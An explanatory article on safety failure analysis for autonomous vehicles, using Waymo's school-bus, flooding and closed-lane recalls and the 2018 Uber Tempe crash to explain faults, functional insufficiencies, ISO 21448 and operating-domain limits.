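# How autonomous systems without contextual understanding fail, and how their failures are analysed

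## A robotaxi and a stopped school bus

Failure analysis is the branch of safety engineering that works out how a system can go wrong, ideally before it does. Engineers developed its best-known methods for aircraft, nuclear plants and other machines whose parts wear out or break. They now apply those methods, with some difficulty, to autonomous systems that run on learned software, such as driverless cars and programs that sort medical scans. These systems respond to the features their makers trained or programmed them to detect, and they can act wrongly when the right action depends on something else about the situation.

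Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had this problem with American school buses in autumn 2025. When a US school bus is picking up or dropping off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a small hinged stop sign, called a stop arm, from its left side. Texas law, which covers most of the incidents that schools reported that autumn, requires an approaching driver to stop and wait, but Waymo's cars had trouble staying stopped.

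### The software release of August 2025

Waymo explained what had happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer uses to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, of a defect. This is the company's own account, though the law required it to provide one.

The driving software already had features to keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles", a class that takes in public buses and school buses. On its own this is sensible, since a robotaxi that blocks a city bus is a nuisance. Then came the driverless release of 20 August 2025, which changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September, and from then on the following could happen:

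1. A car slowed or stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car was yielding, the software classed it as possibly impeding the bus, or some other priority vehicle.
3. To stop impeding, the car drove on, with the bus's signals still active.

The first event that Waymo later traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus, halted, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side, passing close to students who were getting off. The two events may be the same, but neither Waymo nor the regulator, NHTSA, confirms this in these filings. A media report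 of the Atlanta event led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, which it described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because cars running Waymo's software were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that other such incidents had very likely happened already.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in how often the cars passed school buses. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the matter, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, and decided on a recall. The filing of 10 December covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so none had to be brought in for the recall.

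According to the filing, the corrected software no longer prioritises making way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour from 25 September to 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, more than Waymo did, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo. Waymo counted only citations that it linked to one particular behaviour, while the district counted all illegal passes of its buses, whatever their cause. The district also reported five further incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made its changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those five could have happened during the staged rollout. Waymo said the update had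 made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. A year later, the regulator opened a query into whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### The morning of 12 January 2026

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the later incidents, which unfolded differently. The NTSB is the federal body that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them.

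At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

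The Waymo car, still stationary, sent a question to the company's remote assistance service: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another passenger car passed the bus before a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

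A remote assistant advises the car's software but does not drive the car. Waymo wrote in its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that the software sends a query when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could proceed confidently alone. The assistant replies with information or advice, usually within seconds, and the software uses or rejects it. According to Waymo, most queries resolve themselves before the assistant replies.

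The NTSB has not explained why the assistant in the January event answered "No", what the assistant could see then, or how much the answer influenced the software's decision to go. The order of events suggests that the answer led the car to proceed, but the board has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

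Even so, this failure clearly happened in a different way from the one in Waymo's recall filing. In the autumn, cars yielded to a bus and then moved because a competing rule took precedence. In January, the software was checking whether there was a bus with active signals at all, and a person gave a false answer. The November correction could easily be sound and still make no difference here, because it concerns what the car should do when a school bus has its signals on, and a system that has accepted the answer "No" would not apply it. Both failures result in a driverless car moving past a bus while children may be crossing the road.

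### What sort of system this is

A *narrow AI system* is one built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. Waymo's software counts as narrow even though driving includes merging, parking, yielding and much else. It has to behave correctly around school buses without any general knowledge of schools, children or what a bus is for, beyond the relevant parts that its makers have put into its training or rules.

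*Autonomy* here means that the system carries out its task without a person operating it. Waymo places its cars at Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. NTSB explains that a Level 4 vehicle handles all of the driving within certain areas or conditions, and nobody has to be ready to take over. An autonomous car can still take advice. By Waymo's description of remote assistance, the car on East Oltorf Street was driving itself when it passed the bus, even though remote assistance had given it a wrong answer.

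Driving software commonly works as a chain. Sensing turns data from cameras and other instruments into a picture of the car's surroundings. Prediction estimates what each road user will do next, planning uses those estimates to choose a path, and action turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Investigators follow the same chain to find where a wrong movement began. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, along with the paths the software had planned and the trajectories it had predicted for other road users. It also asked for further views of perception and planning wherever the video left a decision unexplained.

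Waymo's account of the autumn events lets us roughly locate the failure in the chain. Sensing seems to have worked, since the cars did slow or stop for the bus. The change was in prediction, and it affected planning, where keeping out of the way took priority over staying still. As far as anyone has reported, the wheels and brakes carried out the plan. The January event is harder to place in this chain because the decisive information seems to have come from outside the car.

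### Fault, failure, hazard and harm

Engineers distinguish between a "fault" and a "failure", though people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard source for the distinction.

A *failure* is an event in which a system stops doing what it is required to do. At a stopped school bus, the failure occurs when the car pulls away. Avižienis and colleagues count an event as a failure if the system departs from its written specification or if the specification described the system's job badly. The second case matters a great deal for software, which can follow its instructions exactly and still do something dangerous. Car-safety engineers use the term *functional insufficiency* when a design limit produces unsafe behaviour although nothing is broken.

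A *fault* is a defect in a part, a program or its data that can lead to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, a wrong state inside the system. Many errors never affect the system's outward behaviour. The autumn events can easily be read this way. The software already contained a rule that could prioritise moving out of the way over waiting for a school bus, but the rule had done no known damage. The new prediction method then began to produce the state "this car is impeding a priority vehicle" at school-bus stops, and the rule acted on it.

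One could equally place the fault in the new prediction method and say that the old rule was harmless until it received bad estimates. Waymo's correction changed the ranking, so its engineers evidently put at least part of the fault there. There may be no further fact that settles which account is right. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one depends on judgement.

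The January event also raises the question of what counts as part of the system. In its information request, NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to the driving. Under that definition, the remote assistant is part of the system, and the wrong answer is a failure of one of its parts. If the system is only the car, the wrong answer is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can do damage only where an internal weakness lets it through. The obvious candidate here is a design in which a single "No" is enough to set the car moving, though the NTSB has not established that Waymo's design works like that. The choice of definition affects what people then repair, which is the assistants' training under the broader definition and the software's handling of their answers under the narrower one.

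A *failure mode* is a way in which a part, a step or a function can fail. If the function is "wait for the school bus", setting off too early is one failure mode and never stopping is another. Remote assistance has its own failure modes, such as a wrong or late answer. The same failure mode can have several causes, so knowing that the car set off too early in both the autumn events and the January one doesn't explain why it did so in either case.

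*Harm* is the injury, damage or other loss that people want to avoid. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm if the surroundings are bad enough. Thomas (2013) emphasises the "worst-case" surroundings in the teaching slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, and the school-bus incidents show why. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians stayed fully functional while its cars passed the buses, and no collision resulted. But in one of the Austin incidents, Claims Journal reports, the car briefly stopped and then went on while a student was crossing the street. The hazard was the same as on a pass with nobody in the road, although the surroundings were more dangerous. An analyst who counted only collisions in the recall filing would have found nothing to study.

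### Working forwards and working backwards

The main methods of failure analysis can mostly be grouped by where they start. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give an example chain of events: moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. In forward analysis, the analyst starts with a possible fault, such as the moisture, and asks what would follow from it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the classic example. In backward analysis, such as fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with the injury, or the hazard just before it, and asks what would have to happen to produce it. For the school bus, a forward analyst in August 2025 might have started with the new prediction method and asked what the car would do if the method wrongly indicated that a vehicle wanted to get past. The analyst would reach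 the bus only by following the error into the old rule about priority vehicles and considering a priority vehicle that had stopped on purpose. A backward analyst would have started with a car moving past a bus with its arm out and asked what could cause that. The priority rule is one possible cause. Another is a wrong reply from a remote assistant, which a forward analysis of the prediction software would have had no reason to cover.

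## Failures in which nothing breaks

When Waymo's cars drove past school buses, no one reported a broken camera, brake or computer. Much of car-safety engineering involves looking for parts that break and designs that were implemented incorrectly. The main standard for that work is ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that can be dangerous even when they work as designed.

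### What each standard covers

ISO 26262 concerns hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour", meaning a failure or a departure from what the designers intended. The cause is either a random hardware failure, in which a part wears out or breaks unpredictably, or a systematic failure, which comes from a development mistake such as a software bug and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this approach implicitly treats a system as safe if it carries out its design perfectly.

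The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) states the same assumption openly in the introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). This newer standard covers cases where the assumption is false, particularly in systems that rely on sensors and complex software to make sense of their surroundings. Its subject is usually shortened to SOTIF.

ISO's scope includes misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. It also includes help from a remote assistant where that help can affect the vehicle's decisions, so the mistaken "No" in Austin would be covered. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, such as fixing a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool a sensor. The table below sorts some invented reasons why a car might not brake for a pedestrian.

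| Why the car does not brake | Type of cause | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| A solder joint in the radar unit cracks | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| A programmer enters feet where the design calls for metres | Software bug, a systematic fault | ISO 26262 |
| The software cannot pick out dark clothing at night soon enough | Functional insufficiency (performance) | ISO 21448 |
| The design provides only for people at crosswalks | Functional insufficiency (specification) | ISO 21448 |
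| The driver thinks automatic driving is on when it is off | Foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448, with ISO 26262 |
| An intruder sends the brakes a false command | Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 |

A single analysis can turn up failures that fall under different standards. A German case study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), identified 103 scenarios in which something could go wrong. Only 55 potentially fell under ISO 21448. Most of the rest were faults and breakdowns in control units or communication networks, which fall under ISO 26262.

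### Insufficiencies and their triggers

A *functional insufficiency* is either a limit on what the system is technically able to do (a performance insufficiency) or a specification, possibly incomplete, that gives the wrong behaviour or none at all for some situation (an insufficiency of specification). Either one counts only if, when a triggering condition activates it, it contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves the system unable to deal with certain foreseeable misuse. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standard's definition of a *triggering condition* as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for the system's reaction.

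A weakness is therefore a functional insufficiency only if it can lead to hazardous behaviour. Poor night vision, for example, does not qualify in a shuttle that runs only by day. In its 2021 draft of the standard, ISO suggested calling a weakness a "potential functional insufficiency" until someone has shown that it can lead to such behaviour.

The triggering condition is also distinct from whatever makes the behaviour harmful. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, separate the two by asking whether a condition affects the system's input and whether it affects the outcome. Suppose a car relies on a camera to see obstacles. Bad weather that hides an obstacle from the camera can be part of a triggering condition. A slippery road can make the resulting crash worse, but it can't cause the camera to miss the obstacle, because the camera doesn't register friction. Some conditions,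 such as the obstacle itself, affect both the input and the outcome.

Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour". Its diagrams explain the term through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, whose own definitions depend on hazardous behaviour. To avoid this circularity, Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and the other terms are defined from these.

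In one example, an automated car follows a truck with plates of ice on it. The car's sensors can only partly observe the truck's load, so the car does not increase its distance. This limited sensing is a performance insufficiency, and the ice on the truck is the triggering condition. When the ice falls, the car makes the evasive manoeuvre that its designers specified for falling loads, but the manoeuvre is inadequate. This second insufficiency is in the specification, and its triggering condition is the falling ice.

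The two types are not always easy to separate. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a front radar as an example of a performance insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a detection range chosen badly for the intended roads as an example of an insufficiency of specification. The same radar could fit both descriptions if its range is limited and somebody decided that this range was sufficient. The distinction is still useful for repairs, because more training data may improve a weak detector but can't supply a decision that nobody has made.

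### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected potentially impassable water but continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that the water swept the car into Salado Creek and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems and estimated that all of them had the defect.

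Waymo's recall form describes the defect as behaviour: on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that might be impassable. The box for the cause is blank, so readers have to infer what failed.

The specification may have had a gap or an error. Perhaps nobody had decided what a car should do about doubtful water on a fast road, or somebody had decided that slowing down was enough. Slowing down would have been a defensible choice, because stopping in 40 mph traffic is also risky. The failure may instead have come from a limit of performance. The water was only "potentially" untraversable, and software that estimated its depth better could have stopped for a flood and driven through a puddle. Waymo's wording suggests a problem with the specification, because it concerns how the car responded to water it had detected. But the company's later work seems to have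 addressed both possibilities. Before it reopened to San Antonio passengers in September, it updated the software to detect floodwater better and to adjust the car's navigation, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxi after April flooding incident* (2026).

By Waymo's account, the sensors picked up the water and the car slowed, so an engineer who checked the car part by part would probably have found nothing. Comparing the car with another in the fleet would not have helped either, because the whole fleet shared the design. A test against the specification would have exposed the problem only if the specification said that the car must stop. Someone needed to ask what the car does when it meets water it can't assess on a fast road.

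Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The cars still responded to water in the same way. In the terms of ISO 21448, the remedy made the triggering condition rarer but left the insufficiency in place while engineers worked on a final fix. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. In May, after a heavy downpour, another car became stranded in Atlanta.

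Stopping can also cause problems. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Koopman and Widen describe earlier robotaxis that stopped to avoid a possible crash and then blocked emergency vehicles. If the new rule is to stop for doubtful water, analysts need to examine that rule too.

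### The crash in Tempe

The Tempe crash is better documented. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to supervise it.

The NTSB reconstructed how the software had interpreted the pedestrian. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

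| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
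| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, since a car should not hit a bicycle or an unknown object either. The trouble came from how the software predicted an object's movement, using its past positions and a typical goal for that type of object, such as travelling along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it was standing still. As a result, although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the software treated her as a series of new objects that were either stationary or heading up the next lane.

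A correct classification would have helped only partly, because the software did not give pedestrians a goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian for long enough.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another design choice delayed the braking. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so the system held back the brakes for one second after detecting an emergency while it checked the danger or the operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if braking within its limit of 7 m/s² could prevent the collision altogether. This was impossible because the car was doing about 43 mph when the emergency began, roughly 22 metres from the point of impact, and stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres. After the one-second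 delay, the system therefore sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the inattention of the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. It also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing causes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, so the crash was not purely a software failure. ISO 21448 also covers the operator's part, listing a driver who stops paying attention to a partly automated car as an example of foreseeable misuse.

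Investigators found no relevant mechanical defect, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The discarded history, the missing goal and the withheld braking look like insufficiencies of specification, because the software was doing what its designers had built it to do. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

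To find this failure, an engineer would have had to examine the classifier and the predictor together, because neither checking each part separately nor measuring the classifier's accuracy in the ordinary way would have revealed it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that missing an obstacle for a moment is often harmless, because the car can brake harder afterwards, while a persistent miss may be impossible to make up for. In Tempe, the prediction rule turned brief classification errors into a lasting error about where the pedestrian was going.

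Uber could have found the flaws by reviewing the design with a pedestrian crossing mid-block in mind, and it had good reason to consider one. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators said that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and the company trained them for it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history, to allow for jaywalking and to brake even when it could only soften an impact. It also phased out the one-second delay. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but the changes do address the weaknesses that the investigators found.

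### Is this just another name for a specification error?

A sceptical engineer could object that none of this needs a new concept. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A specification ought to say what a system must do in every situation that it will meet.
2. In San Antonio and Tempe, the cars did things that their makers did not want, as the makers' later changes show.
3. If a system follows its specification and does something that its makers do not want, then the specification is wrong, and somebody made that mistake during development.
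4. Engineers already call a mistake of this kind a systematic fault, and they already have methods for reviewing requirements.
5. Therefore "functional insufficiency" names nothing new, and the cure is to write better specifications.

ISO accepts much of this argument and grants that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it says they need different measures. The methods of ISO 26262 are designed to find departures from the intended function, so they are little use when the intended function is itself the danger. This is true, but the sceptic could reply that ISO should simply have extended the older standard.

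Learned software is hard to specify completely. To build a classifier that tells pedestrians from bicycles, developers collect labelled examples, and training produces a function that fits them more or less well. Nobody writes down the rule the classifier uses. If few of the examples show a person pushing a bicycle at night, the classifier may get that case wrong without contradicting any written specification. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry, lists insufficient training data as a source of unsafe behaviour without any malfunction.

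Every detector would violate a specification to "identify every pedestrian", because, as Koopman and Widen observe, sensors have limited range and not every radar pulse comes back. All cars would be permanently faulty by that standard, so calling one of them faulty wouldn't help anyone decide what to repair. It is more useful to ask how often the detector misses people, in what circumstances, and whether the rest of the car can cope when it does.

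Prediction is even harder to specify. Engineers can compare a perception system's output with what was really there, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that prediction and planning have no such ground truth. A good prediction reflects the range of things that could happen, so if the software gives a pedestrian a one-in-ten chance of crossing and she crosses, the software wasn't necessarily wrong.

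​

This reply answers only part of the sceptic's objection. It applies to the classifier in Tempe, which no amount of careful drafting would have perfected, but not to the discarded history or the one-second delay, which were rules that people chose and that Uber corrected by choosing different ones. The same may be true of the flooded road, depending on what belongs in the blank box on Waymo's form. "Functional insufficiency" therefore covers both an old problem, the bad requirement, and a newer one, the learned function that nobody can fully specify. There is a practical case for keeping them together, since both stay hidden until a working car meets the wrong circumstances, which an engineer has to search for in either case.

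Koopman and Widen make a different criticism of ISO 21448, that it doesn't go far enough in allowing for incomplete specifications. Under the standard, developers are expected to find gaps by repeated trial, but it still assumes they can make the specification complete enough before the cars go into service.

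## Context, operating limits and out-of-context inputs

Whether developers can make a specification complete enough depends on what it has to cover. The rule "stay out of closed lanes" is easy to write, but a row of cones, a line of flares, a sign at the foot of a ramp, or a police officer shaking her head at the driver can each close a lane.

*Context* means the facts about a situation that affect what the right action is but that the system does not respond to, so it varies between systems. For a car that does not read ramp signs, a closure posted on a sign is context. Once the car is trained to read the signs, context is whatever relevant facts it still does not respond to, such as the fact that last night's road crew forgot to remove the sign.

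An *out-of-context input* is one whose correct handling depends on context the system does not use, even if each element of the input is familiar. People easily confuse such inputs with ones that are out of bounds, statistically unusual or new.

### Out of bounds, unusual, new, or changed in meaning

The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions that a system's makers designed it for, such as places, types of road, weather and users. An input that conflicts with those conditions is outside the domain, even if it looks ordinary. On a map, Waymo labels its deployment area in northern California as its operational design domain and marks an expansion that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, approved on 21 November 2025. Such a map shows whether a street is inside the deployment area, but not whether a crew has closed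 one of the street's lanes tonight.

An input is statistically unusual if it differs from most of the training data. A new kind of object belongs to none of the categories the system learned. Engineers check for both by comparing the input with the training data, but that comparison may show nothing odd when a familiar scene has changed in meaning. The table gives an invented freeway example of each case.

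| Problem | Example | What someone must know to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operational design domain | Snow falls on a car that its maker approved only for dry and wet roads | The stated limits, and the weather |
| Statistically unusual input | Forty identical red vans pass in a row | How often such scenes occur in the training data |
| New kind of object | A wind-turbine blade lies across two lanes | Which categories the system learned |
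| Familiar scene with a changed meaning | Ordinary cones close an ordinary lane | What the cones are there for |

The problems can overlap. The turbine blade is both new and statistically unusual, and a snowstorm may be all four. They can also occur entirely separately, since the red vans need no special handling and the cones need a great deal.

### Closed lanes and hand signals in 2026

Waymo's cars repeatedly had trouble with changed meaning in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to file, describes the earlier incidents. In Phoenix, Arizona, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into lanes with active construction.

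Waymo said the software might have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possibility resembles the competing rule behind the school-bus failures of the previous autumn. The company suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 driving systems and sent out new software from 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

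Waymo cars continued to have closed-lane incidents with the new software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the next set of recall documents, which list eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the three cars that, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame that same week.

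In the other freeway incident that month, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, holding back vehicles while a crew cleared debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo car came up to the stopped line, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap and the car went back to waiting. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder. Potter dates the incident to 6 November, but Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, gives 10 November.

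On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite the corrections made after May. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles "within their operational design domain", in the words of MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). By that wording, closed lanes are inside the domain, so the cars should have been able to handle them. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

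Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, both apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the permanent remedy when it filed. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car probably set off when it could no longer see the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this defect on 6 November.

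The officer's signal still applied after the officer disappeared from view. To follow it, a car has to retain information from a few seconds earlier. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness.

Some of these incidents may not be examples of changed meaning, because the cars may have failed to detect the cones or signs. That would be an ordinary perception error, and Waymo's June wording is consistent with it. But cones, patrol cars and officers are not new kinds of object, and nobody has suggested that the cars had left their approved area.

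### Leaving the freeway

Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until the closed-lane remedy is ready. This narrows the operational design domain, as Waymo's first remedy for flooded roads did, but does not change how the software interprets a closed lane.

The measure works because a car can tell from its map and position whether it is about to join a freeway. Waymo could not have excluded closed lanes directly, because the car would have had to recognise them, and that was the ability in doubt. A limit on the domain is only useful if the car, or someone supervising it, can check the limit without solving the problem that prompted it.

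This also makes the restriction broader than the problem. The cars stay off all freeway lanes to avoid the few that are closed, which makes passengers' trips longer. They still encounter cones and traffic officers on surface streets, where no map boundary separates the difficult cases from the easy ones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so its engineers can still collect examples of the situations that caused the trouble.

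### Why a narrow system might be bound to misread context

Waymo corrected its software in June and had to file another recall over closed lanes in November. One explanation is that the first correction was poor. A more general one is that no list of corrections could ever be long enough. The general argument can be put like this:

1. In an open setting such as a public road, the right action depends on an open-ended range of facts.
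2. Nobody can list all of these facts in advance, and no finite set of examples contains all of them in all their combinations.
3. A narrow system responds only to what its makers listed or what it learned from examples.
4. Therefore some situations will turn on a fact to which the system does not respond, and in some of those it will act wrongly.

The second premise comes from logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of the logical approach to artificial intelligence, described what they called the *frame problem* in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted to prove formally that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a number and telephoning. To complete the proof, they had to state that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. The logic did not imply this, because the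 description of an action covered only what the action changed.

With *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, a programmer might need up to *m × n* statements that a particular action does not change a particular fact. For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is 100,000 statements, nearly all of them too obvious for a person to think of.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much broader argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A program that stores facts has to select the ones that matter now. To do this it must identify what sort of situation it is in, but it can only do that if it has already picked out some facts as relevant. Adding a rule for recognising situations doesn't solve the problem, because the program then has to determine when that rule applies. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are always in a situation already, with bodies, needs and habits that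 make some things stand out before any reasoning starts.

On this view, a traffic break is hard for an autonomous car because nothing about a swerving patrol car shows which facts matter. The patrol car might be chasing someone, avoiding debris, or signalling everybody behind it to slow down.

### Objections to the argument

The first premise is true of public roads, but engineers can choose a less open setting. A driverless train on a fenced track, with doors along the platform edge, has little need to understand police gestures, because its builders have excluded most of the circumstances that might otherwise affect what it should do. A robotaxi company can do some of this by avoiding freeways or storms, but somebody might put out a cone on any street its cars serve.

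Even if the facts are endless, the sensible responses may be few. A driver who meets a line of stopped cars may be looking at a crash, a film crew or a family of ducks, and waiting is right in every case. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the journalist Mack Hogan writes that he had never heard of a traffic break before meeting one in California, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car anyway. A cautious default can cover many situations that nobody listed, but no single default is safe everywhere. A car that always waited behind stationary vehicles would wait indefinitely behind a parked truck, so it needs some way to tell a queue from a row of parked vehicles, and that again depends on context.

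Logicians made a similar discovery about the frame problem. Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 that, for a large class of cases, a programmer can write one statement per fact, listing the actions that change it, and assume that no other action does. The example above then needs about 1,100 statements, including one per action to say when it is possible, instead of 100,000. The original technical problem is therefore much less serious than it looked in 1969.

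Reiter's method still relies on someone knowing which actions change each fact and what could prevent them. McCarthy raised this as the *qualification problem*. *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates it with the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river by boat. The boat will carry them unless it leaks, has no oars, or has something else wrong with it, and no list of such faults would be complete. A program can assume that there are no faults unless it has information to the contrary, and this is usually correct. The same kind of assumption causes the failures discussed here, when a lane that was open this morning has closed and the car has missed the evidence.

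A trained network does not need to have seen a situation to handle it, so learned systems appear to escape the second premise. A network that has seen enough cones in enough places may respond properly to a new arrangement. How well this works depends on which regularities the network learned, and it may have learned a shortcut that held in the training data but fails elsewhere. More driving data helps, but situations that occur once in millions of miles are slow to collect.

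Other people can also supply some of the missing facts. Waymo's June remedy included changes to identify planned construction zones in advance. Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, emergency officials can send a company an electronic request to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car that receives this instruction does not have to work out from flashing lights that firefighters need the street. The system only helps after someone sends a request, and an officer who steps into an intersection to direct traffic is unlikely to send one first.

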